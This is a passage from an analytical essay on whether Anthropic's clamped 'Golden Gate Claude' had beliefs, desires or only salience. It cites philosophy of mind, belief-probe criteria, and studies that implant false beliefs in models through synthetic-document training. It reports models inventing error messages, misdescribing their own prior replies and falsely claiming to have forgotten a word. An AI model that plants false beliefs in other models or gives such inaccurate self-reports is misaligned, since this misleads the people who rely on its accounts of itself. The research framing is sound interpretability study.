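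Chalmers discusses the amplified bridge feature, though he doesn't name the public demonstration. He says that Claude "starts talking obsessively" about the bridge and treats this as evidence that the feature corresponds to a concept, but he doesn't conclude that Claude believed or wanted anything. He thinks sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts than propositions, and that it isn't obvious from published work that they capture attitudes such as goals.

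He allows for exceptions. A feature for unsafe code might correspond to the proposition that this code is unsafe. A feature for sycophancy might mark a tendency in behaviour rather than a concept, because a person can flatter people without thinking about flattery. The bridge feature looks like a more ordinary concept, judging by what activates it.

Chalmers also separates dispositional attitudes from occurrent ones. A sleeping person still has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France. An occurrent attitude is currently active, like a judgment someone is making. He suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations would encode occurrent ones. The clamp changed Claude's activations but not its weights. So if it gave Claude a false belief about itself, that belief was an occurrent judgment, and the weights still encoded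 whatever they had before about Claude being an AI. The distinction is less clear than it would be for a person, though, because the clamp also changes what the model is disposed to say while the clamp is on.

Amplifying a feature and observing the effects is a reasonable way to identify the concept it represents, but it may not show whether the system has a belief or a desire involving that concept. Chalmers gives the example of a unit that, when amplified, makes a system "talk about or seek out cats", which he counts as some evidence that the unit represents cats. Either behavior is about equally useful for identifying the concept, but seeking cats out suggests a desire, while talking about them need not.

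### Direction of fit

The best-known attempt to distinguish belief from desire starts from a story the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe published in 1957. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man comes home without something on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective's record doesn't match what the man bought, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the detective's record because it should change to match the world, while a desire is like the shopping list because the world should change to match it. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit.

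In 1994 Michael Smith turned the metaphor into a claim about causes. He argued that someone who believes that $p$ will usually stop believing it after a perception that not-$p$. A desire that $p$ usually survives the same perception and leads the person to try to make $p$ true.

This test would give a misleading result for the clamped feature. The feature stays at the same strength whatever the user writes, so it survives all contrary evidence, as a desire would, but only because researchers hold it there. It also has no $p$ to make true, since "the Golden Gate Bridge" is not a proposition. The test makes sense only for states that form in the layers after the clamp, such as whatever produced the answer "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

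Those layers could in principle form a belief and a desire together. Smith argued that no single state can have both directions of fit. One reply, in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that the two directions can attach to different contents. For example, someone who believes that racism is wrong may thereby want there to be less racism, which is a different proposition. Likewise, a model could believe that it is the bridge and want to talk about the bridge, so evidence for one attitude would not be evidence against the other.

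*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) poses a serious dilemma for Smith's test, concerning the perception that not-$p$. If the person really perceives *that* not-$p$, they already believe not-$p$, and the test explains belief by appealing to belief. If it merely looks to them as if not-$p$, the test gives wrong answers. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. Desires can fail the test too. A fair-weather fan really wants the team to win, but the desire vanishes once the team starts losing.

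Sobel and Copp conclude that direction of fit may be no more than a metaphor, and that a workable account would have to distinguish belief from desire by many differences in what they do. Others have tried to defend the idea, including Gregory (2012), who argues in *Changing direction on direction of fit* that it should be read normatively, roughly as a matter of how beliefs and desires ought to relate to the world. Sobel and Copp had already objected to earlier normative accounts on the grounds that a state is subject to the norms for belief because it is a belief, so those norms can't be what makes it a belief.

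I would not want to lean on the test for Golden Gate Claude in any case.

If the model keeps saying that it is a bridge after a user tells it that it is an AI, it might have a stubborn belief, or it might have no belief and just keep producing sentences about being a bridge. The clamp might also have caused it to misread the correction.

### Two standards for attributing attitudes

Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, ties belief to prediction. One can predict what an object will do from its physics, or from its design, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. One can also treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls this the intentional strategy. In his view, a system believes that $p$ if the most predictive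 intentional interpretation of it includes the belief that $p$, and believing consists of nothing more.

Dennett doesn't attribute beliefs and desires to everything whose behaviour they correctly predict. He gives the example of a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but Dennett rules it out because everybody already knew that, so the beliefs and desires add no predictive power.

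The same check applies to Golden Gate Claude. Someone who knows about the clamp can already predict that the bridge will come up in answers about recipes and pelicans, so saying that the model also *wants* to talk about the bridge is useful only if it helps predict something more. It would add nothing at a hundred times the feature's maximum, where models tend to repeat one token endlessly. Dennett makes a similar point about an alarm clock full of liquid helium. You can no longer predict what the clock will do from its design, so you have to go back to physics.

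Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied the predictive standard in an experiment. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions about the same unknown fact, including requests for a probability, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

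Such a sceptic may hold the other standard, on which a belief is an internal state with the right causal role. Researchers who apply this standard, as Friedman and Duede (2026) describe in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, look for a state inside the model that carries information, has a content and affects what the model does. They then check whether it meets the conditions for exactly one attitude, such as belief, desire or intention. Friedman and Duede report that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein see an advantage in using this approach on language models, because behavioural evidence about the models is limited but access to their internals is perfect.

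Friedman and Duede are less optimistic. They point out that a state could meet many of the conditions for belief and still be what philosophers call acceptance, which means treating something as true for a practical purpose. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial without believing it. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the state changes when the practical stakes change, which a snapshot of a network's activity won't show. I think Golden Gate Claude supports their point about as well as any example could.

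Anthropic knew exactly which vector it was adding and where, but that isn't enough to determine what attitude, if any, the model had as a result.

### Three changes that produce the same behaviour

Behaviour alone is incomplete evidence of what a system believes or desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that many philosophers who define attitudes by what they dispose a system to do hold that belief and desire can only be specified together, because what someone does depends on both.

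A speaker is answering a question about pasta and could add a remark about the Golden Gate Bridge. The speaker adds it if the following score is positive:

$$s = p\,u - c$$

Here $p$ is the chance, in the speaker's estimation, that the listener cares about the bridge, $u$ is the value the speaker places on a relevant mention, and $c$ is the cost of interrupting the answer. With $p = 0.02$, $u = 1$ and $c = 0.3$, the score is $0.02 - 0.3 = -0.28$, and the speaker sticks to pasta. Now make one change at a time:

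- Raise $p$ to 0.5. The score is $0.5 \times 1 - 0.3 = 0.20$. The speaker has a new belief about the listener.
- Raise $u$ to 25. The score is $0.02 \times 25 - 0.3 = 0.20$. The speaker has a stronger desire to make relevant remarks about the bridge.
- Leave $p$ and $u$ alone and add a bare push of 0.48. The score is $0.02 - 0.3 + 0.48 = 0.20$. The bridge comes up more readily, although the speaker's beliefs and desires are the same as before. This is the closest of the three to salience.

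All three speakers mention the bridge, and by the same margin. The score depends on $p$ and $u$ only through their product, so any pair that multiplies to 0.5, such as $p = 0.1$ and $u = 5$, gives the same result. Observing this choice more often would therefore never distinguish the three speakers.

Varying the penalty $c$ for mentioning the bridge doesn't distinguish the three cases either. The score is $0.5 - c$ in each, so all three speakers stop mentioning the bridge at the same penalty. In this example, willingness to accept a penalty shows only how strong the overall tendency is, although it is usually one of the signs of desire.

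Other tests separate the three changes. Asking the speaker how likely the listener is to care about the bridge gives an answer that depends only on $p$. Convincing the speaker that the listener doesn't care at all sets $p$ to zero.

| Change | Score | Stated chance that the listener cares | Score after learning that the listener doesn't care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.28 | 2% | −0.30 |
| Higher $p$ | 0.20 | 50% | −0.30 |
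| Higher $u$ | 0.20 | 2% | −0.30 |
| Bare push | 0.20 | 2% | 0.18 |

We can identify the speaker with the new belief by the chance each speaker states. Once the speakers hear the news about the listener, only the one with the bare push keeps mentioning the bridge.

Researchers who study real models face the same problem. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how language models weigh missed illnesses against false alarms in medical diagnosis. A model that declines to diagnose an illness might assign it a low probability, or it might give a lot of weight to avoiding false alarms. So they asked the model separately for the probability of illness, then estimated which weights on the two errors best explained its decisions.

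### Where the example fails for a language model

The example assumes that one can change $p$ without changing $u$. Yamin and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the models the true probability of illness in each case. If this had changed only the models' beliefs, one could have predicted the benefit by holding their estimated costs fixed. Those predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual benefit (−0.26). When the researchers let the costs change too, the correlation rose to 0.75. They estimated the new costs from the same decisions whose benefit they were predicting, so some improvement was to be expected. But the failure of the first predictions suggests that information about probabilities also altered the models' apparent preferences.

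The example also assumes that the answer to the question about the listener depends on $p$ alone. But a clamped model processes the question and generates its answer with the clamp on. A mere push towards the bridge could raise the stated chance from 2% to 50%, making the push look like a belief. Rewording the question wouldn't avoid this, and switching the clamp off for the question would remove the condition the researchers were trying to study.

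Even without a clamp, a model's answers to some questions are more informative than its answers to others. Smolin and Wilder found that, in the best models, one stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. It captured much less in weak models, and the study did not test Claude 3 Sonnet. Yamin and colleagues found that models described their preferences poorly. The costs that models stated for the task in general matched 24 to 58% of their decisions, while costs inferred from the decisions matched 61 to 82%. A model's statement that it is fascinated by a bridge may therefore be a poor guide to what drives its replies.

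A further assumption is that $p$ stays constant. Once a reply about pasta contains a sentence about the bridge, the text suggests that the conversation is partly about the bridge, and a puzzled user who asks about it makes this more likely still. An effect that began with amplification alone could therefore lead, a few sentences later, to something like a reasonable belief about the listener. Smolin and Wilder showed how much a model's own text can matter by having two models reason about the same case several times. Typically, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written beforehand.

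Finally, the model may not contain a separate $p$ and $u$. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that beliefs and utilities are only one way to organise a set of choices, and that rival theories of decision organise the same choices differently. Economists have to infer the score behind a human choice, whereas *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers can read a language model's scores for the possible next tokens directly. But even a perfect reading of the score gives 0.20 in all three of the cases above, and doesn't show how to divide it into $p$ and $u$.

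### Whether any of the ordinary words fits

Perhaps Golden Gate Claude had neither a belief nor a desire about the bridge, and "salience" is only the least bad of the available words. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously. He notes the view of the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland that belief and desire are crude folk terms, and he expects that researchers may need to engineer better categories for AI. In the meantime, he proposes "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has these, since it represents the current temperature and aims at another one. In the more recent *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers speaks of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly defends attributing beliefs and desires to language models, provided the words carry no heavy metaphysical commitments.

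These proposals make it easier to say that a model has attitudes, but they leave open which attitude the clamp produced. Someone who prefers "quasi-belief" to "belief" still has to decide whether Golden Gate Claude had a quasi-belief that it was the bridge, a quasi-desire to talk about it, or neither.

Dennett allows for a more radical answer, that there may be no fact about exactly what someone believes. He compares people who seem to hold contradictory beliefs or to deceive themselves to an audio amplifier that has partly melted. A wiring diagram describes a working amplifier, and past a certain amount of damage no diagram is correct. The same could plausibly be true of a model that denies mentioning the bridge and later says that it can't resist mentioning it.

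Ordinary words such as "belief" and "desire" also weren't made for anything like the clamp, which holds a concept at a fixed strength whatever happens. People's concepts come and go with what they see, hear and think about. Josh Batson's comparison with a muscle that twitches under an electric shock partly fits, since nobody asks whether a twitching arm believes or wants anything. But a twitch has no content, while Golden Gate Claude produced sentences that were true or false, answered questions about them and sometimes took them back.

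Dennett holds that whether a system's attitudes are indeterminate is an objective matter, which depends on how well rival interpretations predict its behaviour. If a clamped model's stated probabilities, bets and unprompted remarks all fitted one value of $p$, that would favour calling its state a belief. If several combinations of beliefs and desires fitted them equally well, there would be no good reason to insist on calling it either a belief or a desire.

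## False self-belief: the model's claim to be the bridge

The clamped model's statement "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" looks more like a belief than anything else it produced. It is a plain first-person statement, it is false, and the unaltered model answers the same question differently. The case for reading it as a belief starts with what the bridge feature does when it isn't clamped.

### The clamp as false evidence

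Normally, the feature is strongly active when the text refers to the bridge. The later layers acquired their weights in training, when this signal was reliable. The clamp doesn't change those weights, but it keeps the feature strongly active whatever the text is about, so the later layers may process a recipe much as they would a passage about the bridge. Similarly, a pilot whose altimeter has stuck at 10,000 feet can reason correctly and still form a false belief about the plane's height.

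Templeton and colleagues raise the possibility, among others, that a feature's strength represents the model's confidence that the concept is present. If so, clamping the feature at ten times its observed maximum would amount to extreme confidence that the bridge is present, whatever the user has typed.

The feature carries no information about who is speaking, so it doesn't by itself explain why the model says "I am the bridge." The later layers may treat the whole conversation as being about the bridge. If the user then asks "what is your physical form?", the question makes most sense if "you" means the bridge, as in a children's book where a bridge tells its own story. On this account, the model interprets its input sensibly but reaches a false conclusion because the input is false.

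One problem with this argument is that the feature's activity alone is weak evidence that the bridge is present. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own grading, the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. A defender can reply that the clamp holds the feature far above its median activation, and that nearly all the strongest activations are on references to the bridge. The bigger problem is that the clamp sets the feature to ten times its maximum, a value no training text produced. Nobody knows whether such a value functions in the later layers as overwhelming evidence of the bridge or as meaningless input.

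The bridge concept can also be active without Claude making any claim about the bridge. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes a later demonstration in which Anthropic asked Claude to keep the bridge in mind while copying out a sentence on another subject. As Claude copied, "bridge" and "California" were active in what Anthropic calls J-Space, where the company looks for things that Claude is thinking but not saying. The bridge came from the instructions rather than a clamp, so this shows only that the concept can be active without taking over the output.

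### Clamps that changed what the model reported

Three other clamps in the paper made the model misreport something, which makes the false-evidence account more plausible.

The first involves a feature for errors in code. It normally responds to misspelled variable names, division by zero and other bugs in several programming languages, but not to a misspelling in English prose. The researchers gave the model a Python session that correctly defines a function for adding two numbers and then calls it on 1 and 2. With the feature clamped to three times its maximum, the model continued the session with an error message that Python cannot add two integers, and made up a file name and line number for the error.

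The researchers then tried the reverse, giving the model code with a real bug and clamping the feature at −5 times its maximum. The model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. When they added the marker that opens a new line of Python, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, although they warn that this result is sensitive to the prompt's details.

The second is an addition feature, which responds to the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. The researchers showed the model a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for the output on 1 and 2. The unaltered model correctly answered 2. With the feature at five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The wrong answer and the explanation are consistent, as they would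 be if the model had misread the function. But the model wrote the answer first, so it may have produced the explanation to fit that answer.

The third is the closest to the bridge case because it concerns the speaker's identity. It involves a feature for AI assistants, which the researchers suspect plays an important part in how Sonnet represents its own role. With this feature set to −2 times its maximum, the model answered "Who are you?" with "I am a person who is here to help you." The researchers had only suppressed the concept of an assistant, without amplifying a concept of being a person. The model gave a different answer that still fit the question and kept the assistant's job of helping.

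Templeton and colleagues describe the first two cases in terms of belief. They write that the addition clamp "tricked" the model into believing it had to perform an addition, and that the code-error feature can "make Claude believe" that correct code will fail. But they write only that the model starts to "self-identify" as the bridge, which could describe just what the model says. The press was less careful, as in VentureBeat's headline *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*.

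The difference in wording may be an accident, but there is some reason for it. "This code contains an error" and "this function adds" are close to being propositions, and the coding features respond to roughly those conditions, whereas the bridge feature doesn't respond to the speaker being a bridge. The coding cases are good evidence that a clamp can change what the model computes about its input, but weaker evidence that it can change what the model represents about itself.

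### Criteria for belief in a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for finding beliefs inside a model. They look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism by which the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses that mark to determine its output. The bridge feature marks a topic, so it isn't a candidate for a belief by this standard. To test whether the clamped model believes it is the bridge, we would check whether it marks "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" as true.

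*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. The model can still have false beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein want researchers to establish a method on clear truths before using it to look for errors. They also show why accuracy isn't enough. Earlier researchers had trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal states, to tell true statements from false ones. On one set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Applying this criterion to Golden Gate Claude would require a working probe for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic has not published results from such a probe on the clamped model.

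*Coherence* requires consistent verdicts on sentences that mean the same thing, opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation, and sensible verdicts on combinations. It is the only criterion that can be applied using the public record, and only roughly, because the model's statements have to stand in for its internal states. In Anthropic's research example, the model said that it was the bridge. In the chat that riceissa saved, it said that it had no physical form and later that it was looking at the bridge from nearby. If these statements all express beliefs, the beliefs are inconsistent. Wilder's *Do LLMs have beliefs* takes the behavioural approach and holds that attributing beliefs is productive when a system behaves coherently enough to support predictions. These replies would give little basis for predicting what the model would next say it was.

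*Uniformity* requires the model to represent truth the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers, or about the model itself. Nobody can check this for Golden Gate Claude without internal readings. Herrmann and Levinstein include the criterion partly for practical reasons, since a method that works in only one domain can't reveal beliefs in another. They acknowledge that better tools might change what uniformity looks like.

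*Use* requires the representation to guide the output in the way a belief would. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. A researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and checks whether it recommends a newspaper instead. The bridge clamp resembles this test but shows only that the model uses the concept of the bridge. To show that it uses a judgement about its own identity, researchers would have to find that judgement, change it and see whether the model's other answers about itself changed too.

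Newer models do fairly well on these criteria. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, found that large models are strongly sensitive to truth and that steering along the probes' directions reliably changes behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and training probes on diverse data produced truth directions that held across domains. These results make it reasonable to ask whether a clamp can give a model a false belief, but answering that for Claude 3 Sonnet would still require measuring that model.

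### How deep an implanted belief goes

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give models false beliefs and then measured how deep those beliefs went. They worked mostly with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and used 24 false claims ranging from plausible news to violations of basic science. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

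Their first measure is generality. A model that really believes the claim about cakes should use it when writing code for a smart oven, discussing safety in a commercial bakery, and estimating what bakeries spend on oven maintenance. The second is robustness, which they tested by telling the model to reason from first principles, asking it to find mistakes in a text that assumes the false claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. The third is whether the model internally represents the false claim the way it represents true ones.

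They compared three ways of implanting the claims:

- A persuasive system prompt led the model to use the claim in related tasks, but the apparent belief often collapsed under challenge.
- Targeted edits to the weights, which link a subject to a new fact, did badly on nearly every measure.
- Training on 40,000 synthetic documents that take the claim for granted, mixed with ordinary web text, often produced something that passed all three measures.

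Even the documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text stating it.

"I am the Golden Gate Bridge" belongs with the claims that contradict basic knowledge, since Anthropic trained Claude to describe itself as an AI. Clamping differs in kind from all three methods, so their success rates don't apply to it. The same measures could be used to test the bridge claim, but nobody has done this. No one has published bakery-style questions about the consequences of being a bridge, and the model never claimed to be the bridge in Rice's chat, so Rice never argued with that claim.

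Slocum and colleagues also found that a model can have a fairly deep false belief with little salience, meaning that the model rarely brings it up. Models trained on the synthetic documents alone tended to mention the implanted subject in answers to distantly related questions. Mixing in web text and putting a special marker in front of each synthetic document greatly reduced these mentions without much reducing the depth of the belief. Frequent mentions of the bridge are therefore not enough to conclude that Claude believed anything about it.

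### The model still called itself Claude

The most obvious objection to the false-belief reading is that the public model identified itself as Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, both times a user asked who it was. Someone who believed they were a bridge would presumably say so when asked.

There are three replies. First, the public clamp may have been weaker than the tenfold clamp behind the research example, so the belief might have appeared only at the higher strength. Second, the two answers are partly compatible, since something could be named Claude, come from Anthropic and have a bridge for a body. Third, inconsistency doesn't prove the absence of belief. The model with the false law of gravity relied on that law in one task and rejected it in another.

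The first reply is fair, but it means the evidence for the belief comes from a setting the public may never have seen. The second fails for the saved chat, because there the model said it had no physical form. On the third, the belief is at best shallow, because a claim that appears in answer to one question and disappears in answer to the next lacks generality by the standards of Slocum and colleagues. The objection rules out a thorough replacement of Claude's picture of itself in that conversation, but Claude may still have made a brief or local false judgement in the research example.

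### The bridge as the answer that fits the question

A simpler explanation is that "what is your physical form?" asks for a physical object, and the clamp makes the bridge far more available than any other. The unaltered model rejects the question's assumption and says it has no physical form. The clamped model names the bridge, which it could do without any lasting belief about itself.

Templeton and colleagues' work on ordinary answers shows that an active feature matters more for some questions than for others. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features that most favoured "Sacramento" included those for Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers, California and capital cities. When the sentence was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still had large effects, but the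 California feature had little.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the same clamp could produce both of the model's answers about itself. Suppose the model chooses between its usual answer, with score $a$, and an answer involving the bridge, with score $b$. A language model turns scores into probabilities like this:

$$P(\text{bridge}) = \frac{e^{b}}{e^{a} + e^{b}}$$

For the question about physical form, let $a = 5$ and $b = -3$. The chance of the bridge answer is about 0.03%. If the clamp adds 9 to $b$, the chance rises to 73%. For "Who made you?", let $a = 8$ and $b = -6$, since a bridge is a poor answer to a question about a maker. Adding 9 to $b$ now raises the chance to only 0.7%. With the same clamp, the model would therefore usually claim to be the bridge but almost always name Anthropic as its maker.

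Fluent elaboration adds little evidence against this explanation. Once the model has written "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", that sentence is part of the text, and adding that its physical form is "the iconic bridge itself" continues it. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues found that a model that reasons in writing before it answers rarely reversed a true or false view once it had settled on one early in its reasoning.

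The AI-assistant clamp also fits this explanation. It suppressed the usual answer to "Who are you?", so the model gave the next most suitable answer, that it was a person.

A defender of the belief reading can respond that ordinary self-description might work the same way. When unaltered Claude says it is an AI model, concepts of AI are presumably active and supply the answer. If that answer expresses a belief, the claim to be the bridge could too. I think this is partly right, but the ordinary answer has a lot of support elsewhere.

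Unaltered Claude can also say who made it, explain that it runs on computers and deny that it has a body, and these answers are largely consistent with one another. Nobody has shown that the altered model's answer "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" is supported by a similar set of consistent answers.

### The assistant and the model

The claim may also belong to a character. A language model can continue almost any text, including a Python session or a quarrel between two people, and Anthropic trained this one to write the part of an assistant called Claude. The "I" in its text refers to that character. It isn't obvious that the network has every belief the character expresses, just as a novelist doesn't share every belief of a narrator.

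Templeton and colleagues found some of the features behind this character by asking the model questions such as "What is it like to be you?" and looking for features that were active on these but not on a question about the weather. These included features for robots, ghosts and souls, employees in service jobs, and fictional characters who discover that they are fictional. Josh Batson told Scientific American that the model's representation of itself draws on "sci-fi archetypes" and on news articles about language models. The researchers warn against reading these features as a set of beliefs, because the model might use features for emotions to produce a denial that it has any.

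If the assistant is a character that the model writes, the clamp may have changed that character. The network could then correctly represent that the speaker in the text is a bridge. The false belief would exist only within the story, just as a character in a novel can be wrong about who they are.

In its description of the public demonstration, Anthropic denied that it had asked the model to do "some play-acting". This rules out an instruction to pretend, but leaves open whether the altered activations led the model to write a different character. The model wrote to Rice that it had decided to "pretend" to be in San Francisco, but the same reply also misdescribed its earlier messages, so it isn't much evidence of pretence.

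Slocum and colleagues found a way to distinguish pretence from belief, at least when an instruction causes the pretence. They told a model to pretend that a false claim was true. It kept up the pretence well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. The models trained on synthetic documents kept affirming the claim much more consistently under scrutiny. A researcher could similarly tell the clamped model to drop any role and answer sincerely. If it then said it was an AI, that would favour pretence or slot-filling. If it still claimed to be the bridge, the result would be harder to interpret, because the clamp would keep steering the model in a way that an instruction to pretend does not.

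Another possible test is to amplify the bridge feature together with a feature that Templeton and colleagues associate with openness and honesty. When they asked unaltered Sonnet to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, which is impossible for a model that can still read the conversation. When they amplified the honesty feature, it answered accurately. Amplifying both features might show whether the model could still describe itself more accurately.

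The distinction between model and character applies less clearly to the code-error case. The printed prompt is a bare Python session with no user or assistant, yet the clamp still led the model to continue correct code with an error message. So a clamp can distort more than how the assistant talks about itself. But the model was still continuing a text, and perhaps it was writing the kind of session in which code fails.

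### Separating a belief from a filled slot

Believing that one is the Golden Gate Bridge implies a particular age, location, weight and maker. Asking about these directly isn't enough to test for the belief, because a model whose bridge concept has been amplified could answer "How old are you?" with the bridge's age as easily as it could give the bridge's name. Better questions have short answers that don't mention the bridge, so that amplifying the concept doesn't directly favour one answer over the other.

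| Subject | Question | If the model believes it is the bridge | If the bridge only fills slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Did you exist in 1950? | Yes, since the bridge opened in 1937 | No |
| Location | Are you closer to Los Angeles than to New York? | Yes | It has no such location |
| Weight | Do you weigh more than a bus? | Yes | No, or it has no weight |
| Maker | Did an AI company make you? | No | Yes |

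Researchers should ask each question in many fresh conversations, because an earlier claim to be the bridge may itself lead the model to give matching answers. Suppose the clamped model answers that it is the bridge in 60 of 100 conversations. If this reflects a belief, it should answer that it existed in 1950 in roughly 60 of another 100. If amplification only makes the model name the bridge where an answer calls for a thing to be named, the second figure should stay close to that of the unaltered model.

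Researchers should also ask the clamped model about someone else. If it says that the user's sister has the form of a bridge, or that she weighs more than a bus, its claim to be the bridge probably doesn't reflect a belief about itself in particular. This control would be easy to run, and the false-belief reading predicts that the model will describe other people normally, since believing that you are a bridge gives you no reason to think that other people are.

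If the model claims to be the bridge again after being corrected, the clamp could be restoring a belief or just filling the same slot again. Checking which answers change together is more informative. Once the model accepts that it is an AI, its answers about age, location, weight and maker should all change if they depended on one belief about its identity, but some could stay the same if each came from a separate slot.

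The researchers would also need to check that a change came from the correction and not just from a longer conversation. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues measure whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as the text grows. Their multiple-choice questions accept any option as correct, so that a model's skill at the task doesn't distort the result. A version for the clamped model could include conversations of equal length without a correction.

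Finally, strong steering can damage a model's general ability, and a damaged model might fail to draw the consequences of a belief it has. The researchers could check this by asking the clamped model whether the Golden Gate Bridge existed in 1950 and whether it weighs more than a bus. If the model gets these right but answers the same questions about itself as an ordinary AI would, poor reasoning can't easily explain the difference.

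## Salience: the bridge intruding on unrelated topics

Most of Golden Gate Claude's recorded replies mention the bridge without making any claim about what the model was. Josh Batson gave two examples on Hard Fork. When a user asked about its favourite food, the model recommended eating on the bridge and named cioppino, a San Francisco fish soup. When a user wanted a program that loads a file, the model wrote one that opened goldengatebridge.txt. Kevin Roose read out a recipe for spaghetti and meatballs that starts with ground beef, breadcrumbs and salt, then calls for warm water "for good visibility", and ends with the bridge and a mile of beach to walk along after the meal.

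A speaker could answer like this without any false belief if the bridge came to mind too easily, so salience is the least demanding of the three readings. But "salience" can mean several things, and the clamp may have caused only some of them.

### What salience means for a language model

A concept is salient to the extent that it comes up readily in thought or speech, whatever the speaker believes or wants about it. This excludes incentive salience, psychologists' term for a kind of wanting. There are at least three ways to make the definition more exact for a language model.

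- *Probability of mention.* Take many prompts that have nothing to do with the bridge. Salience is how much more often the replies mention the bridge with the clamp on than with it off.
- *Capture of attention.* Attention weights, which add up to one, determine how much information a token takes from each earlier token. Salience is a shift of these weights towards tokens related to the bridge, or away from tokens that the task requires.
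- *A raised prior.* A prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence. Salience is a higher starting probability, inside the model, that the text concerns the bridge.

A concept can be easy to detect inside a model while getting little attention and staying out of the text. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to avoid various concepts, and trained simple classifiers to detect each concept in the model's internal vectors. Even when the model obeyed, the classifiers detected the forbidden concept much more strongly than when the prompt never mentioned it. But the model's average attention to the words for the concept was slightly lower than when the prompt mentioned it without forbidding it.

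The evidence about Golden Gate Claude is mainly its mentions of the bridge. Nobody has published the clamped model's attention weights or any measurement of its priors. Detecting the bridge concept inside the model would show little, since Anthropic amplified that concept.

### How the clamp reaches the text

The clamp adds nearly the same vector at every token. There are three routes by which this could put the bridge into a recipe.

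The bridge vector's most direct route is straight to the output. It stays in the residual stream through the last layer unless a later layer cancels it. The model then scores every possible next token by how well the final vector lines up with that token's direction. If the bridge vector lines up with the directions for "Golden" or "fog", their scores rise. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that vectors added close to the output of two open models shifted token probabilities in this way, perhaps largely bypassing attention. Anthropic's clamp acted halfway through the model, so the remaining layers had much more opportunity to transform the vector before it reached the output.

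The second route goes through those layers. If the clamp acts as false evidence of the bridge, the layers may compute at the word "flour" some of what they would compute at the word "bridge". Attention can then carry the result to other tokens.

An attention head, one of the units that move information between tokens, computes a query $\mathbf{q}_i$ for the current token, and a key $\mathbf{k}_j$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_j$ for each token it can draw on. The product $\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j$ is a score for how relevant token $j$ is. The head turns the scores into weights and copies over the weighted sum of the values. Suppose the clamp shifts every query by $\mathbf{a}$, every key by $\mathbf{b}$ and every value by $\mathbf{u}$. (This ignores the rescaling of vectors and the encoding of word order.) The new score is

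$$(\mathbf{q}_i + \mathbf{a}) \cdot (\mathbf{k}_j + \mathbf{b}) = \mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j + \mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{k}_j + \mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}$$

The last two terms are the same for every token $j$, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. *DISCO* (2025) proves the corresponding result for steering keys. Only $\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{k}_j$ can move attention, and it moves it toward tokens whose keys match the shift in the query. For example, if the scores are 2 for "pasta" and 0 for "red", the weights are 88% and 12%. Adding 3 to both scores leaves those weights unchanged, but adding 3 only to the score for "red" raises its weight to 73%.

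The values behave differently. Because the weights $w_j$ add up to one,

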